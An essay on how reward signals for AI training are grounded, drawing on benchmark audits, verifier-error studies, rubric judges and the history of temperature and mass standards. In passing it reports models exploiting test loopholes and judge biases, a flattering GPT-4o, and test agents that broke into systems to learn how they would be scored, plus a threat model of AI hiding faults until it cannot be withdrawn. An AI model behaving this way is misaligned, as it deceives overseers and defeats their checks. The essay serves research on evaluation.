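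They also count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because the user has eaten the cake. They distrust judgment that comes before the consequences, whoever makes it. This puts them close to Liang and colleagues, who collected feedback in hindsight. By their standard, a unit test is only partly grounded, because the code is actually run but a programmer decided beforehand what it should produce.

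### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies have widely used to measure coding ability. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests. It passes if its change satisfies the tests that came with the original human fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. Three experts reviewed each candidate task before it entered the set, so there was more reason than usual to treat these tests as ground truth.

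OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description didn't ask for. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three faults.

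The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, which is still well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organization. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, its audit was good at finding tests that reject correct code but not tests that accept bad code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) deals with that opposite error. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them.

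METR treated the 68% as a measure of noise and divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by it. Even after this correction, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were merely untidy, but others broke different code or didn't fix the bug.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they accept 34% of AI changes, the share of good ones is then 34/68, or 50%. Suppose they also accept 10% of bad changes. The share x of good changes then satisfies

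0.68x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.34,

which makes x about 41%. METR's correction would then be too generous to the AI models. Other features of the study count against them. The models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer usually would, and the newest one dated from 2025.

Maintainers have a good claim to be the standard, because they decide what goes into the project and have to maintain it afterward. But their verdicts aren't very repeatable, since the same projects had once accepted all 47 human changes.

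The two audits examined different tasks and used different standards for good work, which may explain why they seem to conflict over how often tests reject it. METR had maintainers review some changes that failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a change worth merging. OpenAI looked at the hardest tasks and checked whether their tests could reject a working solution. A change can work well enough to satisfy OpenAI's reviewers and still be too messy for a maintainer to merge.

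OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). AI agents working with a researcher flagged 27.4% of tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The engineers were more likely to name weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault.

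By then the pass rate of leading models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are weak, and a model can pass others if it has memorized the original fix. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description never clearly specified, but the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's later history.

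### What training does with a verifier's mistakes

A program that checks mathematical answers has to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

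The answer key itself may be wrong. Other work in the survey found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked part of the general knowledge test MMLU and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error. Among the virology questions it sampled, 57% did.

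How much such errors matter for training depends on their pattern. Suppose a verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, and that nothing else about an answer affects its chance of being misjudged. A wrong answer then earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − m. Training compares answers within a group, so what counts is the difference,

J = 1 − f − m.

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, J is 0.7, and the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With every reward correct, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed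 30%.

A checker's mistakes are much worse when a model can learn to cause them. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made a checker accept any response that contained the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A checker like this can look accurate at the start, when few responses contain the word, and become useless once training has made the word common.

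Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the same pattern in programming. They trained a model on an incomplete test suite with deliberate loopholes. The model's score on that suite rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. They used the complete suite as ground truth, but it is only a longer list of tests, and the SWE-bench audits show how such lists can fail.

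### A correct proof of a different statement

Proof checkers avoid many of these problems. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules of logic. An accepted proof settles the formal statement. But somebody has to translate the original question into Lean, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful.

Problem 124 in an online catalog of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how the two can differ. Given a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, one forms a sum of distinct powers of each base and adds the sums together. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be reached this way if the fractions 1/(base − 1) add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 do.

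The answer may depend on whether 1 counts as a power. In the easier version it does, so 15 can be written as (9 + 1) + (4 + 1). The harder version excludes 1, so 15 can't be written as a sum, and it can exclude other small powers too. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof that Lean accepted, but the statement was the easier version of the problem. Erdős was partly responsible for the confusion. He and three coauthors had published the harder version as a conjecture in 1996, but when he posed the problem again he left out the condition about common factors, and it isn't clear whether he meant to allow 1. The proof is correct and answers a question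 Erdős arguably asked, but people have to read his papers to decide whether it was the question he had in mind.

Mistranslations are common enough to distort scores. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, so a model could prove them without doing the intended mathematics, and others were impossible to prove, so even a perfect model would fail.

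A developer who wanted certainty about the invoice bug could specify that the export must finish on every possible input and prove that Fix A meets that specification. Fix A would still pass if the developer also required every invoice with a complete address to go out, because it skips only invoices with a blank postcode. A proof could rule out Fix A in favor of Fix B only if the specification required every invoice to go out, and whoever wrote that requirement would already have noticed what was wrong with Fix A.

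### Better scores from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that if a model's mathematics scores go up after training on a new reward, that doesn't mean the reward was tracking good mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, on five different rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
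|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

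Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues think random rewards can produce gains because of clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far one update can raise a word's probability, as a proportion of its current probability. With a cap of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The cap could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to write, even when rewards are random. When the researchers removed the cap, the gains no longer appeared reliably. In the February 2026 revision of their paper,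 they present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released later, Qwen's rate of exact completions fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, the model improved steadily when trained with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and quickly got worse when rewarded for wrong answers.

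*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation but leaves room for another. It reports signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as well, and none in Llama or OLMo. On a cleaner benchmark, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained a little, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The model may simply have been learning to set out its answers properly.

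In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both main explanations. They derive limits on the effect of clipping and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. They also find that random rewards produce gains in Llama and QwQ models, and answers memorized by Qwen can't explain those gains. The studies used different models, prompts and settings, and Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unresolved.

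Whichever explanation is right, a developer who wants to credit a reward with an improvement should also train the same model with random rewards and compare the results. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The developer should also test the model on problems it can't have seen, because a contaminated test makes a poor reward look good. Much of the published evidence comes from one family of models, Qwen, which was used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model.

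### Putting the standard in writing

Many requests have no answer key, but a developer can write down a standard for them. Constitutions and model specifications are the most general of these documents, and describe how a company wants its models to behave. A rubric does the same for a single task or question. The argument for treating these documents as authoritative is that people wrote them carefully and in advance, and that anyone can read them and object.

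Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company aims to keep all its guidelines, training targets and rewards consistent with this document, and gives the constitution final authority where they conflict. It thus openly ranks the text above every reward score. But Anthropic also says it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, so a reader needs knowledge from outside the document to apply it.

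OpenAI ranks its signals differently. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the company's specification. Within limits set by OpenAI, its models should serve what people value, and a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. The word "ordinarily" makes an instruction very good evidence of the target, but not the target itself. If the shop owner wrote only "stop the export from crashing", Fix A would follow the instruction to the letter, but a model that asked why the owner wanted the export to finish would choose Fix B.

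### The judge behind the text

A written principle can't score an answer by itself, so in training a language model usually does the scoring. In its original method, from 2022, Anthropic gave a model two answers and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. It then trained a reward model on these choices and used the reward model's scores to train the final system. The final system's scores therefore came from a model that had learned from another model's reading of the principles.

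A developer who doubts the judge's reading can write a second text to explain the first, with definitions and worked examples, but the judge has to interpret that text too. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a rule can't settle its own application, because an ingenious reader can interpret it so that almost any action complies. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer the interpretation that makes the constitution most coherent as a whole, but Claude then has to judge which interpretation that is. This chain of interpretation ends only when a judge gives a verdict without consulting another rule. Since training uses that verdict, the judge becomes the working standard, even if the developer regards a document as the highest authority.

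Model judges can differ widely in how accurately they apply the same rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 18 model judges applied rubric items that were open to dispute. On the harder half, the judges' accuracy ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. Developers who used the same rubric with different judges would in effect be training on different standards.

Models also learn to exploit their judge's biases. Researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, none of them in the rubric itself, and the models in training learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps.

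A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem, because the text it applies may describe the target badly. In another study from the survey, researchers trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge and compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. As training went on, the share of newly awarded criteria that the model hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share didn't rise. But other judges, comparing answers without seeing the rubric, preferred those of the original model, before this training, on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric properly, but the rubric rewarded the wrong things. A proof checker given a mistranslated statement has a similar problem, except that here the judge can make mistakes too.

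Written principles are useful even though they need interpretation. Courts apply laws that no text fully interprets, and lawyers still agree about most cases. If a judge gave top marks for insulting the user, an outsider could point to the text of any of these documents to show that the judge had misread it. Nobody can check a thumbs-up this way, because it comes with no reasons. The text is least useful where competent readers disagree about what it requires, because the choice of judge then decides the result.

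### Criteria that change during grading

Even the people who write a rubric may not know what they want from it until they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine professionals who build products with language models. Participants used a tool that suggested criteria. They graded a sample of outputs, and the tool then searched for automatic checks that matched their grades. It was built on the assumption that people would know their criteria and could then apply them.

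The participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw kinds of failure they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted old ones based on what the model tended to produce. The researchers concluded that people need criteria to grade outputs but discover some of those criteria only by grading.

The study had nine participants and one tool, so it can't show how common drift is. But a result in Gupta and Joshi's survey also suggests that seeing even one good answer helps a writer work out what to ask for. Models trained on rubrics written with a reference answer at hand scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one.

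Drift can make a standard better or worse. The shop owner might begin with the earlier rubric for the invoice bug, which doesn't mention missing invoices. After reading Fix A, the owner realizes that every invoice also has to go out, and adds a criterion for something they had wanted all along. But suppose the owner then reads forty long-winded explanations and stops minding them. The grades would change in the same way whether the owner had learned that the extra detail is useful or had just got used to what the model does.

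A developer who finalizes the rubric before grading begins prevents the second kind of change but also misses the first. If the rubric changes during grading, early and late grades measure different things, and the same answer might lose points early but keep them later. The developer then has to at least record which version of the rubric produced each grade, and regrade the early answers before comparing them with the late ones.

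## Revising the standard

When the shop owner adds a criterion halfway through grading, a fix that did well under the old rubric fails under the new one. If the old rubric was the measure of good work, it's hard to see what could show that the new one is better. Scientists have had the same difficulty whenever they replaced a standard of temperature or mass. They get around it through epistemic iteration, which Chang defines as creating "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to serve certain epistemic goals better. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate the world, and then refine or correct it based on what they learn.

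In an example from the NYU slides, Fahrenheit tried to measure the temperature that two fluids reach when mixed, but the vessel also warmed or cooled the mixture. To prevent this, the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experiment is meant to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating.

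Suppose the fluids start at 0 and 100 degrees, the mixture alone would settle at 40, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the first reading is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41. Starting the vessel at 41 then gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 41 = 40.1, and starting it at 40.1 gives 40.01. Each round reduces the error to a tenth of its previous size, even though nobody knew the answer in advance. But if the thermometer read 2 degrees too high, the readings would settle at 42. Repetition removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's, so readings can settle on a wrong value.

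Chang took the idea of this kind of repetition from mathematicians, who solve equations by applying one rule at every step. He points out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that no such rule leads from one scientific standard to the next, and that how scientists find the next step needs much more study.

### From touch to the absolute scale

People first judged temperature by touch. They then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when its surroundings feel warmer and falls when they feel colder. A tube like this without numbers is called a thermoscope, and it can show only which of two things is warmer. People trusted it at first because it mostly agreed with touch.

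Scientists later trusted the thermoscope over touch because it was consistent. In one demonstration, someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a lukewarm bucket. The water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, while the thermoscope stays at one level. Scientists still kept most of the judgments they had made by touch, since nobody would have accepted an instrument that showed ice as hotter than fire. Chang calls this the principle of respect. A new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but the old one's authority is not unconditional.

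Putting numbers on the tube required events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's list of candidates includes melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a hand could bear. A thermoscope can test such proposals before it has a scale. If the liquid returns to the same mark every time ice melts, but not every time butter does, ice is the better choice. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. The numbered thermometer kept the thermoscope's ordering and replaced these private scales, so that people in different cities could compare readings.

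After Regnault's tests had made the air thermometer the best available standard, Thomson wanted a scale that didn't depend on air or any other substance. In 1848 he defined a degree so that a unit of heat descending by one degree through an ideal engine would always produce the same amount of work. Where the air thermometer read 200, this scale read about 180. Thomson had assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, and dropped the assumption when James Joule convinced him that engines turn some of the heat into work. His definition of 1854 sets the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

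T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Joule had suggested a relation that would make the theoretical scale agree closely with the air thermometer, and Thomson adopted it as more convenient. According to the NYU slides, the new scale and the air thermometer differ by only about 0.18 degrees at 200 degrees. Thomson kept nearly all of the old scale and treated the theory as the standard where the two differed slightly.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so scientists still had to connect the definition to real thermometers. An ideal gas would follow the absolute scale exactly. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening, where an ideal gas would keep its temperature, and used the slight change they observed to estimate how far each gas departs from the ideal. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant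 and φ is a small correction:

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³.

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Calculating φ requires the absolute temperature T, which φ is supposed to help find. They began with the air thermometer's reading in place of T. At 200°C and standard pressure, φ is about 0.0002, and an error of 0.2 degrees in T changes φ by only about one part in 800. The corrected thermometer then gives a better T, and the calculation can be repeated with that value. Joule and Thomson had stopped after one small correction. Chang thinks scientists also have to show that the corrections keep shrinking, and that thermometers filled with different gases end up on the same scale.

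Chang distinguishes two forms of progress in this history. Enrichment refines a standard without contradicting it, as when thermometer makers added numbers to the thermoscope. Self-correction changes the standard's results, as when people used the thermoscope to correct judgments made by touch, even though touch had first given them reason to trust it. Chang compares self-correction to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them, which he can do because the glasses still work well enough.

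The shop owner can do both with the unit tests. Adding a test for blank postcodes enriches the suite and leaves the other 40 tests in place. Deleting the test that Fix B fails would be a self-correction, because that test checks only the wording of an old error message. Fix B's failure gave the owner a reason to look at the test.

### An object that could not be wrong

From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one cylinder of platinum and iridium kept near Paris. *Kilogram*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the cylinder's mass was exactly 1 kilogram by definition, even if it gained or lost material. Over about a century, most of its official copies gained mass relative to it, by around 50 micrograms on average. Weighing them against each other couldn't show whether the copies had gained mass, the original had lost it, or both.

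The drift later slowed. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that by 2014 the copies had moved by only 1 microgram on average since the comparisons of 1988 to 1992. The working standards, which BIPM used for everyday calibrations, had changed more. Since 1992 BIPM had left the prototype in its safe and checked the working standards against one another. When it compared them with the prototype again, it found that all of them had lost mass and that the unit it had been passing on to other laboratories was off by 35 micrograms, although it had estimated the uncertainty at 7. BIPM had missed the loss because the working standards shared it, so comparing them with one another did not reveal it.

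During the same campaign, BIPM washed 16.8 micrograms of contamination off the prototype. Official procedure required the washing, so the kilogram was the mass of the cylinder after cleaning. Even while one object defined the unit, scientists judged which changes in its mass should count.

No measurement could have refuted the definition of the kilogram as the mass of one metal cylinder. If the cylinder lost 50 micrograms, everything else in the universe weighed more kilograms than before. That is consistent, but it makes the mass of every planet depend on the cylinder's condition. NIST adds that the units of force, pressure, energy and voltage all depended on the kilogram. Scientists gave up the definition because it worked poorly as a standard and they had a better alternative. Two very different methods could now connect mass to the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics.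 One uses a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, and the other calculates the total mass of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

The committee responsible had set its conditions beforehand, in BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM (2013)* (2013). At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million, about as much as the copies had drifted in a century. At least one experiment had to reach 2 parts in 100 million. The committee also wanted the mass standards in these experiments compared as directly as possible with the old cylinder, so the old standard was part of the check on its replacement.

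In 2017 the committee listed these conditions as met, but BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM (2017)* restates the first without the word "consistent". The committee also acknowledged there that the latest results failed a standard statistical test, meaning they differed by more than their stated uncertainties could easily explain. It went ahead because it expected the combined value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. It asked laboratories to adopt a shared consensus value until their results agreed better.

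Until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder, so the cylinder could not be wrong. Since then, the kilogram has been defined by setting the Planck constant to exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg·m²/s. No measurement can refute that number either, but any laboratory with the right equipment can now produce a kilogram, and any of those kilograms can be wrong. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes a comparison among ten institutes. As a result, from 1 March 2026 laboratories have to subtract 12 micrograms from any mass they trace to the old cylinder. The consensus value has an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, so the old scale may not have been off at all.

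A gold reward model's scores are right by stipulation, as was the mass of the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram. A developer can still have good reasons to replace the model. Its scores may diverge from those of copies trained in the same way, outsiders may be unable to run it, or the developer may have to keep adding explanations for why answers it scores highly draw complaints.

### What agreement is evidence of

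Chang judges whether a new standard is progress by qualities that scientists recognize as virtues, such as consistency, scope, simplicity and support from other theories, because nobody can compare a standard directly with the truth to see whether it has come closer. This is a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another and don't need a foundation of certainties. Scientists can't settle what temperature is without knowing what counts as measuring it, or the reverse. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, explains that this circle isn't vicious because scientists can improve both answers together. The method seems unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions.

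Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks it supports a stronger conclusion. One reason is convergence, where methods based on different theories arrive at the same value. Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, by watching the random motion of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured it with charged oil drops, and for him that motion was only a source of error. Others obtained similar values from the blue of the sky. These methods all assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't independently prove that it does, but none of them assumes a particular value for the constant.

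Isaac's other reason is precision. Early measurements of the constant gave two or three significant figures, Millikan reached four by 1911, and by 2014 there were at least nine. Scientists can't make 6.0 equal 6.4 by redrawing a category, the way biologists can make birds count as dinosaurs. Repeated measurements can converge only if something in the world stays fixed. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals fixed points in the world and the distances between them, even if scientists later change their minds about what those points are.

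A common cause could also explain the agreement. Fire warms skin, mercury and air alike, and the simplest explanation is a single property that affects all three. People then call that property "temperature". On this account, agreement justifies nothing by itself, but it suggests that the instruments respond to one thing. It can mislead if two properties have moved together in every case examined so far, as length and quality may in a reward model's training data.

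Physicists can largely ignore this dispute because, under all three views, they should look for different methods that agree. But developers have to address it, because a set of judges, tests and rubrics could become steadily more coherent just because they all reward confident prose, and someone who cares only about coherence would struggle to object.

Isaac's argument is hard to apply to rewards, because he requires a measurement to yield meaningful distances, and people who compare two answers supply only an order. The Bradley-Terry formula turns their choices into distances, but only by assuming how choices depend on the gap between two scores. Precision is also less impressive in a model judge, since a stable judge can repeat its scores whatever it is judging. The causal account seems the most useful here, because it leads a developer to ask what the agreeing signals have in common,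 and a count of the invoices sent can help answer that.

### Retraining the judge

Reward models already go through something like iteration. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that training them is becoming a recurring step instead of a one-time one. After each round of training, the developer collects human choices between the assistant's new answers and retrains the reward model on them. This should help with the problem Gao and colleagues identified, that a reward model fails on answers unlike those it learned from. But *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies how such rounds affect overoptimization, found no earlier systematic work on the question.

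*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in a commercial chatbot system. Each new reward model did better on the newest batch of human choices without getting worse on earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. In Chang's terms this is enrichment, since the reward model covered new kinds of conversation without reversing its old judgments. An error in the guidelines would run through every batch, so these results aren't evidence that the guidelines were right.

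In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the language model and the reward model take turns improving each other. The reward model is retrained on older comparisons labeled by the original reward model and newer ones between the language model's answers before and after an update. The language model performed worse with either kind alone than with both. The researchers suspect that the older labels prevent forgetting, while the newer comparisons help the reward model keep up with changes in the answers. This resembles the principle of respect, although the older labels also came from a model. If the newer comparisons are labeled on the assumption that an update made the answers better, the loop can't detect when it made them worse.

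A reward model can help revise the preference labels it is trained on. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) cleans up human preference data for reward models that handle both images and text. After several models vote on the labels, the pipeline keeps every label that agrees with its own reward model and uses a group of other AI models to relabel the rest. It then retrains the reward model on the result and repeats the process.

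Suppose the reward model wrongly prefers the longer answer in 100 pairs, and the human labels are right for 80 of them. The reward model agrees with the 20 wrong labels, so they stay. The 80 correct labels are sent to other models for relabeling, which can only add errors. If those models share the bias in half of these cases, the number of wrong labels rises from 20 to 60. Relabeling can only help in pairs where the reward model is right, because any label it disagrees with is wrong. The process therefore reinforces the reward model's preferences, unless the relabeling models are more accurate.

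Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and uses a reference model to measure how far the language model has moved. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that when DPO runs for several rounds and each round's finished model becomes the reference for the next, a bias from noisy preferences becomes part of the new starting point and may grow. BIPM made a similar mistake when it checked its working standards only against one another.

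Such a loop settles if each round passes on only part of the error it inherits. Suppose each round keeps a share k of the previous error and adds one unit of new error. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 units. If k is 1, the total grows by one unit every round, and if k is greater than 1, the growth accelerates. Fresh human judgments keep k small only for errors that the people judging can see.

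Recursive reward modeling, which researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2018, is meant to help people see more of what they are judging. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those assistants then help people judge harder tasks, which lets developers train more capable assistants, and so on. For the invoice bug, one assistant could count the invoices sent under each fix and another could list the situations that no test covers. The owner would still decide, but would know about the missing invoices before choosing Fix A.

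Scientists extended microscopy in much the same way. Chang recounts that they first checked electron microscopes against optical ones at magnifications where both worked, then relied on the electron microscopes for details that no optical microscope could show. A developer can likewise test an assistant on cases that experts can judge without it, hoping that its errors stay small on harder cases that nobody can check directly. If an early assistant overlooks a kind of fault, people who rely on it may train the next one to overlook that fault too.

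### How rewards differ from temperatures

Rewards, unlike temperatures, are subject to Goodhart's law, because a model in training changes to raise its score. A cold thermometer changes what it measures too, by slightly cooling a small bath, but scientists can predict the effect and subtract it. Capable agents may also investigate the standard itself. In August 2026 METR reported that AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to be looking for information about how the testers would score them.

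Developers can respond by keeping some signals out of training, much as teachers don't hand out the exam in advance. Training then doesn't directly optimize for the hidden signals. But developers still optimize for them if they keep selecting the versions that score best on them, and agents that look for the scoring method may find it. So this response requires good security and a supply of new checks, neither of which Regnault needed.

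A deeper difference is that repeated refinement may never converge on one standard. Tal doubts that it can settle how to measure well-being in the way it settled how to measure temperature, and cites the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's argument that ethical considerations help decide whether a questionnaire is valid. For example, someone might be exhausted from caring for a sick parent but believe it is the right thing to do. That person would score low on a questionnaire about mood but might score high on one about meaning. More data won't show which questionnaire measures how well the person's life is going, because the answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. Tal also reports Leah McClimans's finding that uniform questions aren't always desirable, since people may need open-ended ones to say what matters to them.

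This doesn't apply equally to everything people want from AI systems. Whether 212 invoices went out is as definite as whether ice has melted. Where methods keep disagreeing, developers can learn that they have been treating several things as one, and use separate standards for accountants and for people in a hurry. Chang gave similar advice to psychiatrists, who feared that their categories couldn't be real because every edition of their manual changed them. He said that categories may change as long as each revision builds on the last, and that there can be more than one good way to classify things. People also revise their ethical views iteratively, by testing principles against particular cases. But two people can both do this carefully and reach different conclusions, and then the developer still has to choose whom the system serves.

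Chang's account also assumes that scientists survive their mistakes. When a line of research leads nowhere, as alchemy did, they can start again. In the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this may not be possible with advanced AI. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably be fine if that process works for AI, so research should focus on the cases where it fails.

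One such case is a problem that nobody notices. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Fix A does the same to the invoice export. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback also has this effect, because it fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see. People may also not know what to look for. In another example from the essay, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily become a bomb. Similarly, the harm from leaded gasoline took decades to appear, and laboratory tests wouldn't have revealed it.

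Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always rewarded people for hiding problems and humanity is still here, and answers that organizations with only human abilities could hardly have wiped out humanity. That's a fair answer about the worst outcomes, but iteration can still help. Developers can look for hidden faults in weaker models, release systems in stages and make sure they can withdraw them, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. They can also plant known faults to test their checks, since a check that misses those will probably miss others. None of this helps if a system behaves well until it is too powerful to withdraw. Developers would then need good reasons to trust their standard before relying on it, and past corrections would supply only some of them.

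### Telling correction from drift

A good revision usually explains the mistakes of the standard it replaces. In the three-bucket example, each hand misjudged the water because it had just been in hotter or colder water. The missing invoices likewise explain why the owner's old rubric overrated Fix A. But if the owner merely stops minding long-winded explanations after reading forty of them, nothing has shown that the earlier, lower grades were wrong. The developer could ask someone who hasn't read the forty to grade a few. If that person finds them too long, the owner has probably just got used to them.

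It also helps to store the first reward model and the first set of human choices, so that a developer can compare every later version with them directly instead of only with the version before. A difference doesn't prove that the new version is worse, just as the 35-microgram difference alone didn't prove which piece of metal had changed. But if the new reward model reverses verdicts on easy cases that people never disputed, the developer should find out why before using it.

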